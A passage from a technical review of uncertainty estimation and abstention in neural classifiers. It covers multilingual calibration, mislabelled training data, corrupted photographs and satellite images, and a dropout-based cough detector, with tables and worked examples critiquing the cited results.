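The correlation with loss favours scores based on softmax. When a prediction is correct, its loss is the negative logarithm of the highest probability, so loss and softmax response rank all correct predictions in the same order. A high τ is therefore weaker evidence that a score catches errors than a high ROC-AUC. The values of τ are also hard to interpret. The Danish LSTM labelled 93% of words correctly, so about 86% of all word pairs consist of two correct predictions, and τ for softmax response should be at least 0.73. The best reported value is 0.50, possibly because the loss includes the extra weight that training gave to rare labels.

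The negative values for whole sentences mean that sentences with higher average uncertainty tended to have lower loss. A system that used this average to decide which Danish sentences to withhold might keep the worst ones. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, suggests that the scores of a few words distort the average, though using the highest uncertainty in each sentence gave similar results. The English task has one label per request, so it does not have this problem.

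### Worse ranking with more training data

On the Danish tweets, DDU BERT's uncertainty followed its loss most closely when trained on the fewest sentences. Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning makes a pretrained network lose features that would have made it uncertain about unfamiliar text. An LSTM trained from scratch has no pretrained features to lose, which would explain why the effect was smaller for LSTMs.

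The training schedule complicates this explanation, because every network trained for the same number of steps regardless of the size of its training set. A network with 1,000 sentences therefore trained on each one four times as often as a network with 4,000. Since the larger set did not bring more fine-tuning, any additional forgetting would have to come from its greater variety of examples.

A simpler possibility is that more data removes the errors that are easiest to detect. Suppose a network trained on 1,000 sentences makes 20 mistakes on the tweets, 15 of them with high uncertainty. If more training corrects 12 of those 15, only 3 of the remaining 8 mistakes have high uncertainty, so uncertainty looks less useful for finding mistakes even though the network has improved. Comparing the two networks' uncertainty on the errors they share would help to distinguish this explanation from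 forgetting.

The effect is also far from universal. In Finnish, more training data improved the correlation for DDU BERT. The Danish result comes from only 109 tweets, so it could depend on a few unusual ones. Repeating the training with five random seeds does not reduce that risk.

More Danish data did improve the BERT networks' macro F1 and made their uncertainty better at separating tweets from news. With the full training set, dropout BERT separated the two with a ROC-AUC of 0.86, but the word-level correlation between its uncertainty and its loss fell from 0.42 on news to 0.17 on tweets. Its uncertainty was therefore a poor guide to which words in the tweets it had mislabelled. Once most inputs are tweets, identifying those errors matters more for abstention than detecting that an input is a tweet.

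Ulmer and colleagues did not measure the error rate after abstention, which depends on overall accuracy as well as ranking, so their results are not a reason to collect fewer labels.

### Ambiguity and disagreement between passes

Ulmer and colleagues also tracked uncertainty word by word through individual sentences. It fell at punctuation marks and rose on word fragments. In the Finnish examples, mutual information (also called BALD) was low compared with the entropy of the average prediction. They conclude that total uncertainty comes mostly from ambiguity in the data and that uncertainty in the model adds little.

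If so, scores based on disagreement discard most of the useful information. For example, if the entropy of the average prediction is 0.60 nats and the average entropy of the single passes is 0.55, BALD is 0.05. Rejecting by BALD then ignores more than nine tenths of the uncertainty, and with ten passes, random variation can easily change the order of such small values. Sampled maximum probability keeps the uncertainty that comes from ambiguity, which is consistent with its generally larger gains in Khallaf and Sharoff's encyclopedia tests.

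However, the regression tests of Djupskås and colleagues showed that low disagreement does not prove that a network has learned enough. The Finnish finding is a little more convincing because the members of the LSTM ensemble, which have separate weights, also disagreed little. But it comes from inspecting a few sentences.

*Uncertainty in Semantic Language Modeling with PIXELS* (2025) reports a related problem in a network that learned English from images of text. The spread over 100 Monte Carlo samples was highest on English text and lower on multilingual datasets, one of which covers African languages. A system that rejected inputs with a high spread would therefore reject English text first. Many inputs also had high loss but low uncertainty. The datasets contain different kinds of text, so the unfamiliar languages may not be the only cause of these results.

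### Little pretraining text

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues trained multilingual BERT and a larger network, XLM-R, on English examples, then measured ECE in languages for which the networks had been given no labelled examples. The tasks were inference (XNLI), choosing a cause or effect (XCOPA), rating Amazon reviews (MARC) and recognising paraphrases (PAWS-X).

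| Task | Model | ECE, English | ECE, average of other languages | ECE, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | XLM-R | 0.073 | 0.133 | 0.191 (Swahili) |
| | Multilingual BERT | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.452 (Thai) |
| XCOPA | XLM-R | 0.145 | 0.201 | 0.293 (Swahili) |
| | Multilingual BERT | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.290 (Swahili) |
| MARC | XLM-R | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.135 (Chinese) |
| | Multilingual BERT | 0.094 | 0.111 | 0.173 (Japanese) |
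| PAWS-X | XLM-R | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.059 (Japanese) |
| | Multilingual BERT | 0.036 | 0.103 | 0.157 (Korean) |

For XLM-R, languages with more pretraining text had lower ECE (correlations of −0.80 on XNLI and −0.85 on XCOPA). But grammatical similarity to English correlated with ECE about as strongly (−0.88 and −0.73). On PAWS-X, the correlation was much stronger for grammatical similarity (−0.93) than for the amount of text (−0.48), and Japanese and Korean had the highest errors despite having plenty of text. Scarce text is therefore only part of the problem, and each task covers too few languages to separate its effect from that of distance to English.

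Correcting the confidence was fairly easy. For XLM-R on XNLI, a temperature fitted on English halved the average ECE in other languages to 0.067, and adding label smoothing reduced it to 0.049. Fitting the temperature on labelled examples from each language, again with label smoothing, gave 0.041. Ahuja and colleagues needed at most 2,500 examples per language, and only 100 for XCOPA. They recommend fitting only the temperature when examples are that scarce, because training the whole network further on the 100 examples lowered its accuracy.

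In *Are Data Augmentation Methods in Named Entity Recognition Applicable for Uncertainty Estimation?*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) compared Monte Carlo dropout with softmax. They trained a multilingual network to find names in about 15,000 English sentences and tested it on four languages, with 20 dropout passes and ten random seeds.

| Language | ECE, softmax | ECE, dropout | Precision-recall area, softmax | Precision-recall area, dropout |
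|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.283 | 0.286 | 0.930 | 0.930 |
| German | 0.313 | 0.316 | 0.920 | 0.919 |
| Spanish | 0.312 | 0.315 | 0.909 | 0.908 |
| Hindi | 0.468 | 0.474 | 0.820 | 0.814 |

Dropout made no useful difference and took 18 times as long. Hindi, which had the least pretraining text of the four languages, had by far the worst results with either method. Replacing words in the English training data with synonyms helped Hindi more than dropout did, raising its area under the precision-recall curve to 0.849 without slowing down predictions. Dropout may have helped only Khallaf and Sharoff's classifiers because they were trained on labelled Hindi sentences and the classifiers here were not. The tasks also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

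### Recent results on low-resource languages

Newer models have a milder form of this problem. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models in 13 languages other than English. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. The excess confidence was greatest in Swahili, at 3.5 points. Fitting a temperature to each language on 500 examples reduced ECE from 0.041 to 0.029. Reusing the English temperature had worked for Ahuja and colleagues, but here it left the models 2.1 points underconfident.

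*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that teaching models to follow instructions in high-resource languages makes them more confident in low-resource languages, with little or no gain in accuracy. Label smoothing reduced this overconfidence without requiring data in the low-resource languages.

For abstention, the practical danger is using one confidence threshold for every language. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Vangala (2026) set a threshold on pooled data from African languages so that a reliability guarantee would hold for 90% of inputs. It did so on average, but held for only 77.5% of inputs in Somali and 83.7% in Tigrinya. One or two hundred labelled examples per language were enough to set separate thresholds that fixed this.

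Using a separate temperature for each language can also improve the ranking when a system receives several languages at once. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 2.0 on an English sentence and 2.2 on a Swahili one. Its confidences are 0.88 and 0.90, so it would withhold the English sentence first. If the English temperature is 1 and the Swahili one is 1.5, the Swahili confidence falls to 0.81, and the network would withhold the Swahili sentence first. The order within each language stays the same.

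Recalibration therefore cannot help much if the ranking within a language is poor. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports ROC-AUC values of 0.62 for Mistral, 0.60 for Qwen 2.5, 0.57 for DeepSeek and 0.51 for Phi on exam questions in low-resource languages. Withholding Phi's least confident answers would have worked hardly better than withholding answers at random.

### Mislabelled training sentences

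A large training set can also be poor because many of its labels are wrong. Khallaf and Sharoff studied noise in sentence difficulty detection, using about 363,000 English and 2.3 million French sentences from Wikipedia and Vikidia, the children's encyclopedia. Every Wikipedia sentence counted as complex, including the easy ones. "Noise" in this study means either a wrong label or broken text, such as a fragment or leftover formatting code.

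The study compared several ways to find noisy sentences before training multilingual BERT. One groups sentences by their internal representations and flags unusual groups. Another flags sentences whose loss stays high during training. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side and each selects low-loss examples for the other. Another method combines label smoothing with a filter for uncertain predictions. ROC-AUC in the table measures how well the classifier separates complex from simple sentences, not how well it ranks its errors.

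| Method | English: flagged | English: ROC-AUC | French: flagged | French: ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | – | 0.52 | – | 0.92 |
| Grouping BERT representations | 0.8% | 0.92 | 49.0% | 0.92 |
| High loss | 6.7% | 0.83 | 19.2% | 0.92 |
| Co-teaching | 43.5% | 0.78 | 33.0% | 0.54 |
| Label smoothing | 20.0% | 0.81 | 25.0% | 0.94 |
| Flagged by both co-teaching and label smoothing | 0.1% | 0.92 | 8.1% | 0.92 |

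Khallaf and Sharoff conclude that filtering is particularly effective on the smaller English dataset, but the gain seems too large for filtering to explain. In the last row, ROC-AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.92 when just 476 of the 363,000 English sentences were removed. So few sentences are unlikely to have reduced the classifier to guessing. The unfiltered training run more likely failed for another reason, perhaps by predicting "complex" for nearly every sentence, since 94% of them had that label. The French co-teaching result looks like a similar failure. Repeating the unfiltered training with several random seeds would show whether filtering had any effect.

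The French results are more credible and show much smaller effects. Label smoothing gained two points, and removing nearly half of the sentences by grouping made almost no difference.

The researchers also read samples of sentences that three methods had all flagged. They judged 138 of 230 English sentences and 159 of 237 French ones to be noisy. Broken text was the most common problem, and wrong labels affected only 46 of the English sentences and 62 of the French. The other 40% of the English sample was fine, and filtering would have removed those sentences too.

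### Wrong labels and noisy inputs

Wrong training labels and noisy test inputs affect abstention differently. Noisy inputs, such as the altered article representations in Holm and colleagues' test, are unfamiliar to a network that has already been trained. Wrong labels change what the network learns, so they can distort its confidence even on ordinary sentences.

The distortion depends on which labels are wrong. Let p be the true probability that a sentence is complex, a the share of complex sentences with the label "simple", and b the share of simple sentences with the label "complex". A network that fits the noisy labels perfectly learns:

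learned probability of "complex" = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p)

If a and b are both 0.1, the learned probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Confidence is lower everywhere, but the ranking by softmax response does not change, so only the cut-off needs adjusting.

Wikipedia labels are likely to be wrong mainly in one direction. With a = 0 and b = 0.3, a sentence that is certainly simple gets a learned probability of 0.3 of being complex, so the network predicts "simple" with a confidence of only 0.70. A sentence with an 80% chance of being complex is predicted "complex" with a confidence of 0.86. Abstention therefore withholds the prediction for the certain sentence before the one for the doubtful sentence. It also removes correct answers from the simple class, the rarer one in these data, which can lower macro F1.

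Dropout would not correct this, because every pass uses weights trained on the same wrong labels. Correcting it requires better labels or an estimate of a and b. Khallaf and Sharoff tried such an estimate, but in French it lowered ROC-AUC from 0.92 to 0.77. They cleaned their test sets by hand and did not test abstention, so how real labelling errors affect uncertainty rankings in this task is still unmeasured.

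## Photographs and satellite images under corruption

Noisy inputs are easier to study with images than with text because a researcher can blur a photograph by a chosen amount and still know the correct label. The researcher can also increase the corruption in steps to see how accuracy, confidence and the benefit of abstaining change together.

### Clean photographs

On uncorrupted photographs, Monte Carlo dropout has mostly been worse than softmax response at ranking errors. Galil and colleagues compared the two on 11 ImageNet classifiers, measuring dropout uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction over 30 passes. The table gives accuracy in percent and ROC-AUC on a scale where 50 is chance.

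| Network | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, dropout | ROC-AUC, softmax | ROC-AUC, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 Large | 74.04 | 74.00 | 86.88 | 86.14 |
| MobileNetV3 Small | 67.67 | 67.55 | 86.20 | 84.54 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.88 | 71.81 | 86.05 | 84.68 |
| VGG11 | 70.37 | 70.21 | 86.31 | 84.30 |
| VGG11, no batch normalisation | 69.02 | 68.95 | 86.19 | 83.94 |
| VGG13 | 71.59 | 71.43 | 86.30 | 84.37 |
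| VGG13, no batch normalisation | 69.93 | 69.71 | 86.24 | 84.30 |
| VGG16 | 73.36 | 73.33 | 86.76 | 85.02 |
| VGG16, no batch normalisation | 71.59 | 71.47 | 86.63 | 84.97 |
| VGG19 | 74.22 | 74.17 | 86.52 | 85.06 |
| VGG19, no batch normalisation | 72.38 | 72.37 | 86.55 | 84.99 |

Dropout lowered ROC-AUC for every network, by 1.7 points on average, and made abstention less effective. Accuracy hardly changed, so almost all of the loss comes from worse ranking.

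Some of the difference between softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout may be due to scoring dropout by entropy rather than to dropout itself. Entropy and maximum probability can rank images differently when there are more than two classes, and with 1,000 classes entropy depends heavily on how probability is spread over the unlikely ones. A fairer test would compare softmax response with the maximum probability computed from dropout samples.

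The position of the dropout layers probably also matters. The standard PyTorch versions of these networks have dropout only near the output. In the ELECTRA experiments on English text, Monte Carlo dropout beat softmax when dropout was on throughout the network, but not when it was limited to the last layer.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv found a larger gap on ImageNet, where dropout's error rate at 60% coverage was more than twice that of softmax response. If their VGG-16 network misclassified about 28% of all images, like the VGG16 without batch normalisation in the table, then about 56% of the images that softmax response rejected were misclassified, compared with at most 41% of those that dropout rejected. The variance score they used for dropout can miss errors when there are many classes, which is probably also why variance did badly in Kamath and colleagues' question-answering tests.

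Choosing a better network helped more reliably than adding dropout. The best vision transformer that Galil and colleagues tested could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, while no other type of network could classify more than 30% at that accuracy. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, also improved both ranking and calibration. Dropout did well in Galil and colleagues' companion study of images from classes absent from the training data, so its poor results on familiar photographs may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

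### Calibration as corruption grows

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early, large comparison of uncertainty methods under increasing corruption. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of corruption to the test images, each at five intensities. Monte Carlo dropout used 128 forward passes, and the deep ensemble had ten networks.

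Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as corruption increased. With mild corruption, all methods had similarly low ECE. With severe corruption, ensembles were best, followed by dropout throughout the network, temperature scaling and ordinary softmax. Dropout in the last layer alone did worse than ordinary softmax.

Five networks provided most of the ensemble's benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or severe corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come only from having more parameters.

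Temperature scaling did well on clean images but gradually lost its advantage as corruption increased, because the researchers had fitted the temperature to clean data. In a separate test on advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction when they replaced some features with random values.

Ovadia and colleagues also measured accuracy on predictions above a given confidence, which resembles abstaining below a fixed cut-off. On moderately blurred images, ensembles and dropout were more accurate than softmax at high confidence. This does not necessarily mean they ranked the images better, because the methods can accept different numbers of images at the same cut-off.

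Suppose that at a confidence cut-off of 0.9, softmax accepts 6,000 blurred photographs and classifies 4,800 correctly (80%), while dropout accepts 4,000 and classifies 3,600 correctly (90%). If 3,600 of softmax's 4,000 most confident predictions are also correct, a stricter cut-off would give softmax the same accuracy and coverage as dropout. Dropout would then have made the 0.9 cut-off safer without improving the ranking of predictions at that coverage.

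The text experiment by Ovadia and colleagues in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* seems to conflict with the noise test of Holm and colleagues, though both used 20 Newsgroups articles. Holm and colleagues found that last-layer dropout greatly reduced overconfidence, whereas Ovadia and colleagues found that it made wrong answers more confident than softmax did. The kind of shift may explain the difference, since Holm and colleagues added random noise to the network's internal values and Ovadia and colleagues used articles on topics absent from training. Holm and colleagues also made 50 passes and dropped half of the last layer's inputs, while Ovadia and colleagues made only five passes and used a dropout rate of 0.1 in their full-dropout network.

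Dropout uncertainty can respond weakly to a change of domain in newer networks too. Müller and colleagues tested object detectors on images ranging from bad-weather scenes to cartoons and tattoos. Accuracy fell sharply, but the entropy of the dropout predictions rose only slightly. They did not include ordinary softmax for comparison, so its entropy may have risen even less.

They also found that the best place for random layers depends on the goal. In the YOLOv8x detector, randomness in the early layers gave the best calibration, but randomness in the later layers ranked uncertain detections best. Choosing the position by ECE would therefore have given a worse ranking for abstention.

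### Cloud, blur and sensor noise in satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested abstention on corrupted satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They froze each encoder and trained a simple softmax classifier on its output, using clean images from four datasets with 10 to 45 classes each.

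They then added synthetic cloud, motion blur or sensor noise to the test images at five severities. Cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at the lowest severity and all of them at the highest. The table shows average accuracy over all 16 encoders and average ECE for the two pretrained groups.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE, satellite pretraining | ECE, everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
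| Blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Nearly all the classifiers became overconfident. Under the heaviest cloud, ECE averaged about 0.50, which implies an average confidence of roughly 65% for classifiers that were right 15% of the time.

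An encoder's calibration on clean images barely predicted its calibration under cloud. At severity 3, Kendall's τ between the encoders' calibration rankings on clean and cloudy images was 0.07, so the two rankings agreed on about 54% of pairs. For accuracy rankings, τ was 0.39. The researchers checked 152 papers on satellite image models and found none that reported a calibration measure, so developers rarely have calibration figures even for clean images.

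The higher severities are harsher than many real changes. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark of new places, sensors and time periods, where accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent. In their own tests, cloud at severity 3 cut accuracy by more than half. Images entirely under thick cloud may not contain enough information for any classifier, and if they don't, the system should withhold every answer.

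### Rejecting the least confident tenth

On clean images, withholding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence improved accuracy. As corruption increased, the gain fell to about zero and became slightly negative for some encoders. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention based on confidence cannot avoid confident errors.

Much of this decline would occur even with a perfect uncertainty score, because the largest possible gain shrinks as the error rate rises. If every rejected prediction is wrong, rejecting 10% of predictions raises accuracy by (1 − E) ÷ 9, where E is the error rate before rejection. That gain is 9.3 percentage points on clean images, 3.8 under cloud at severity 3, 1.7 at severity 5, where 85% of predictions are wrong, and 0.9 under the heaviest noise.

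The negative gains are a clearer sign of poor ranking, because they mean that the rejected predictions were right more often than average. They occurred for the untrained baseline under cloud and for three encoders (OLMo-Base, TerraMind and DOFA-Base) under noise. Another encoder, Clay, had a higher ECE than DOFA-Base at every noise severity, but its gain did not become negative. Lehmann and colleagues' statement that the most overconfident encoders had negative gains is therefore only partly true.

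The researchers also measured the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the actual area minus the area for a perfect ranking of the same predictions. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under cloud at severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5. Galil and colleagues warn that this measure still depends on accuracy.

Let A be accuracy. With a perfect ranking, selective risk is 0 until coverage reaches A, and then 1 − A ÷ coverage. The area under that curve is 1 − A + A log A. A random ranking has an expected area of 1 − A, so:

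excess area of a random ranking = −A log A

The possible improvement over a random ranking is 0.146 at an accuracy of 0.84, rises to a maximum of 0.368 as accuracy falls to 0.37, and then shrinks as accuracy falls further. The last column of the next table shows how much of this improvement softmax confidence achieved.

| Test images | Excess area, softmax | Excess area, random ranking | Improvement achieved |
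|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.038 | 0.146 | 74% |
| Blur, severity 5 | 0.148 | 0.355 | 58% |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 49% |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 29% |

The percentages are rough because they use accuracy averaged over encoders and datasets. They are probably somewhat too high, since −A log A is smaller on average when accuracy varies. Still, they suggest that confidence was much worse at ranking errors under corruption, though still better than chance on average.

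The calculation also explains why the excess area fell again under the heavier sensor noise. With an accuracy of 0.08, even a random ranking has an excess area of only 0.20. Lehmann and colleagues also attribute the fall to low accuracy, not to a recovery of the confidence signal.

A system could therefore still benefit from abstaining if it withheld far more than 10% of its answers. To restore the clean accuracy of 84% under cloud, it could answer at most 40% of the images at severity 3 and 18% at severity 5 with a perfect ranking, and fewer with the actual rankings.

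The system would also need a cut-off that withholds those answers. Lehmann and colleagues say in their introduction that at the highest cloud severity "coverage is near total", meaning the system still accepts almost every prediction while accuracy is 0.15. They do not give the cut-off for this claim, and their other abstention results either fix coverage at 90% or average over all coverages. If average confidence is about 0.65, a cut-off of 0.9 could accept at most 72% of predictions, so near-total coverage would require a lower one.

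### Why confidence may stay high

Lehmann and colleagues propose that the encoders' representations barely move when an image is corrupted, so the classifier has no reason to become less confident. They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of images is arranged before and after corruption. Let each row of X be the representation of a clean image, and the same row of Y that of its corrupted version, with the average of every column subtracted. Then:

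CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means the arrangement is the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

CKA averaged 0.82 for the encoders pretrained on satellite images and 0.61 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Confidence was also more weakly correlated with how far an image's representation had moved in the satellite group (−0.07, compared with −0.17). About 14% of that group's test predictions were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9, and came from images whose representations had moved more than the median distance, compared with 6% in the other group.

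The correlation between CKA and calibration was positive in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, with a median of 0.39, and statistically significant in six. These results are not independent, because the same 15 encoders appear in every combination.

The researchers present the mechanism as a hypothesis because they only measured correlations. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training method. Everyday-photograph encoders often train on blurred or recoloured images, which could better prepare them for corruption. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had a high CKA (0.79) but the fewest confident errors of this kind, so a stable arrangement is not enough to cause overconfidence.

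Accuracy collapses, so the representations must change, since unchanged representations would give the same predictions. CKA can miss a large change because it subtracts the averages, which removes any shift that all the images share.

For example, suppose a classifier uses one feature, with fields at −1 and forests at 1. Its logit gap in favour of "forest" is twice the feature's value, so it classifies both correctly with a confidence of 0.88. If cloud adds 3 to every image, fields move to 2 and forests to 4. CKA is still 1, but the classifier now predicts "forest" for everything, with a confidence of 0.98 on fields and 0.9997 on forests. With equal numbers of each, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% while confidence rises.

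A shared shift would also explain why movement is only weakly related to confidence, because every image would move the same distance. Lehmann and colleagues could test this by measuring how far the average representation moves under each corruption.

In this example, softmax confidence still ranks the errors perfectly, since the fields have lower confidence than the forests. Only the cut-off fails, because any cut-off that accepts the clean images also accepts all the cloudy ones.

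### Attempts to repair the confidence

Temperature scaling made almost no difference under corruption. The researchers fitted one temperature per classifier on 400 clean images. At cloud severity 3, scaling changed average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders with satellite pretraining and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. A classifier that is already well calibrated on clean images needs little correction there, and clean images contain no information about how much correction it will need on cloudy ones.

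Temperature scaling worsened calibration for some encoders. Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE of any encoder at cloud severity 3, at 0.09, but temperature scaling raised it to about 0.16. On clean images, Swin-Tiny had one of the highest ECEs, probably because it was underconfident. Correcting this would also have raised its confidence on cloudy images, where lower confidence had helped its calibration.

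Ensembles helped a little more, reducing ECE at cloud severity 3 by an average of 0.024, from about 0.33 to 0.30, over the 15 encoders with an ensemble result. The benefit was uneven, and for one encoder, Prithvi, the ensemble made calibration worse at severity 5.

This is compatible with the strong results for ensembles in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, where each ensemble combined ten separately trained networks. Lehmann and colleagues instead trained five classifiers on top of the same frozen encoder, so all five received the same distorted representation of a cloudy image and could easily make the same mistake.

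Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that averages over many possible functions instead of fitting one. This change roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A method could produce the same pattern by lowering its confidence on every image, cloudy or not.

Monte Carlo dropout was not among the methods tested. Adding it only to the final classifier would probably help little, since last-layer dropout did worse than softmax on Ovadia and colleagues' corrupted images. Dropout inside the encoder might do better, but many of these encoders would first need further training with dropout.

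### Few training images

The same study also trained the classifiers on subsets of between 1% and 75% of the available images. In the smallest of the four datasets, 1% is about 26 images across ten classes. Calibration was worst with the least training data.

The ranking of the encoders by accuracy was fairly stable. Kendall's τ between the rankings at 1% and 75% was 0.75, which means they agreed on about 88% of pairs. For calibration, τ was 0.28, or agreement on 64% of pairs. The best-calibrated encoder with plenty of data could therefore easily be the wrong choice for a task with few labels.

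The difference was larger than the variation between five random training runs. Part of it may still arise because the encoders have similar calibration errors. On clean images with full training data, ECE ranged from 0.020 to 0.064, while accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so a small change can reorder the encoders by ECE more easily than by accuracy. The experiment compares encoders with each other, so it does not show how well each encoder's confidence ranks its own errors when labels are scarce.

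### Dropout and distance-based scores

Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on the representation instead of on confidence, for example on the distance to the training images. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared such scores with dropout on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The task was to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers, objects from other classes, and random noise. The table gives the ROC-AUC.

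| Score | House numbers | Other objects | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (BALD) | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| Deep ensemble (variance) | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ray's combined score | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

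Dropout was slightly ahead of softmax, but its lead may come from having a more accurate network. The dropout network classified 93.0% of the ordinary test images correctly and the softmax network 87.1%, although they differed only by one dropout layer before the output. The distance scores in the fourth and fifth rows also used the less accurate softmax network.

Ordinary Mahalanobis distance did badly, but Ray's score, which is partly based on it, did best. Ray used representations from an early and a late layer, scaled them to the same length, and combined the distance with entropy and a measure of similarity to the known classes. A small network learned to combine these measures from examples that included house numbers and random noise, so only the "other objects" column tests the network on a kind of image it had not seen in training.

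In Ray's table, leaving house numbers out of training slightly raised the ROC-AUC for recognising them, from 0.916 to 0.922. Ray claims that training on house numbers was important and that leaving them out lowered ROC-AUC to 0.891, but that figure is the table's result for other objects. The rise makes the method look more useful, because it recognised house numbers without training on any.

Deciding when to abstain is easier for images from outside the training classes than for corrupted images of those classes. A CIFAR-10 classifier should always reject a photograph of a house number, because none of its classes is correct. It may still label a blurred photograph of a dog correctly, so rejecting that image could discard a correct prediction.

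The example of fields and forests shows how a distance score could fail on such images. After the shift, the forests at 4 are farther from the nearest training average than the fields at 2, so the score would correctly rate the forests as more unusual. But it would then reject the forests first, even though they are the images the classifier gets right.

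## Cough recordings and the transfer of a cut-off

A wearable microphone could count a patient's coughs between clinic visits, but it would also pick up speech, television and slamming doors. Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, tested whether uncertainty scores could catch the resulting false alarms. They used an existing cough detector, a small network called MobileNetV3, without changing its weights. The recordings came from Coswara, a crowd-sourced collection of 24,322 sounds, 22% of them coughs. The researchers used half to choose settings and the other 12,161 for testing.

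The detector labels a recording a cough if the recording's cough probability is at least 0.7. On the test half, it classified 78.2% of recordings correctly. It found 82.8% of the coughs, but only 50.6% of the recordings it labeled as coughs were coughs.

### Lower uncertainty on wrong predictions

Solkhan and colleagues ran each recording through the network 20 times with dropout on and computed the entropy of the average prediction. Entropy averaged 0.451 nats on wrong predictions and 0.571 on right ones, but abstention helps only if entropy is higher on wrong predictions. Keeping only the most certain half of the predictions lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%, which means that 96% of the discarded predictions were right.

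They attribute this to stable, confident errors by the network. Counting aloud or reciting letters produces short bursts of sound that resemble coughs, and speech accounted for 61% of the 186 false alarms they reviewed by ear. If the network gives such a sound a high probability of being a cough on every dropout pass, the passes agree and the error can't be identified from their disagreement. Disagreement between passes was close to zero for both correct and incorrect predictions.

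This explains why disagreement was useless, but not why entropy ranked the errors backwards. Entropy depends on how close the average probability is to 0.5, whether or not the passes agree, but the detector's label changes at 0.7. The last column of the table gives the distance from that cut-off, measured on the gap between the two logits.

| Cough probability | Label | Entropy (nats) | Distance from the label change |
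|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Not a cough | 0.611 | 1.69 |
| 0.50 | Not a cough | 0.693 | 0.85 |
| 0.69 | Not a cough | 0.619 | 0.05 |
| 0.72 | Cough | 0.593 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | Cough | 0.325 | 1.35 |

A recording with a cough probability of 0.72 is just above the 0.7 cut-off, yet it has lower entropy than one at 0.30, which is far below the cut-off. Every false alarm has a probability of at least 0.7 and therefore an entropy of at most 0.611. A system that rejects the highest-entropy recordings first must discard every recording between 0.3 and 0.7, all labelled "not a cough", before it can reject any false alarm.

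The published percentages imply about 2,190 false alarms and 465 missed coughs, so false alarms were 82% of the errors. The discarded half contained about 240 errors, which could all have been missed coughs. In that case, every false alarm was in the half that the system kept.

The published figures are inconsistent, so it is hard to say how much of the failure the choice of threshold explains. The reported gap between accuracy and confidence implies an average confidence of about 95%, but the reported entropies average 0.545 nats, which is possible only if average confidence is below about 77%. If the 95% figure is right, at most 18% of the recordings can have predicted probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and the threshold explains only part of the failure. Ranking the same predictions by their distance from 0.7 would show how much it explains.

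The experiment also does not show that dropout is worse than softmax, because softmax response would probably have failed in the same way. When the dropout passes hardly differ, their average is almost the same as a single pass, and with two classes, entropy and softmax response rank inputs identically.

### What temperature scaling changed

Solkhan and colleagues next fitted a temperature of 8.57, which makes the probabilities much less extreme. If they had kept the label threshold at 0.7, a recording would have needed an original probability of 0.9993 to count as a cough, and the detector would have missed most coughs. They therefore chose a new threshold of 0.54. On the original scale, this is:

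logit gap = 8.57 × log(0.54 ÷ 0.46) = 1.37

original probability = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−1.37)] = 0.80

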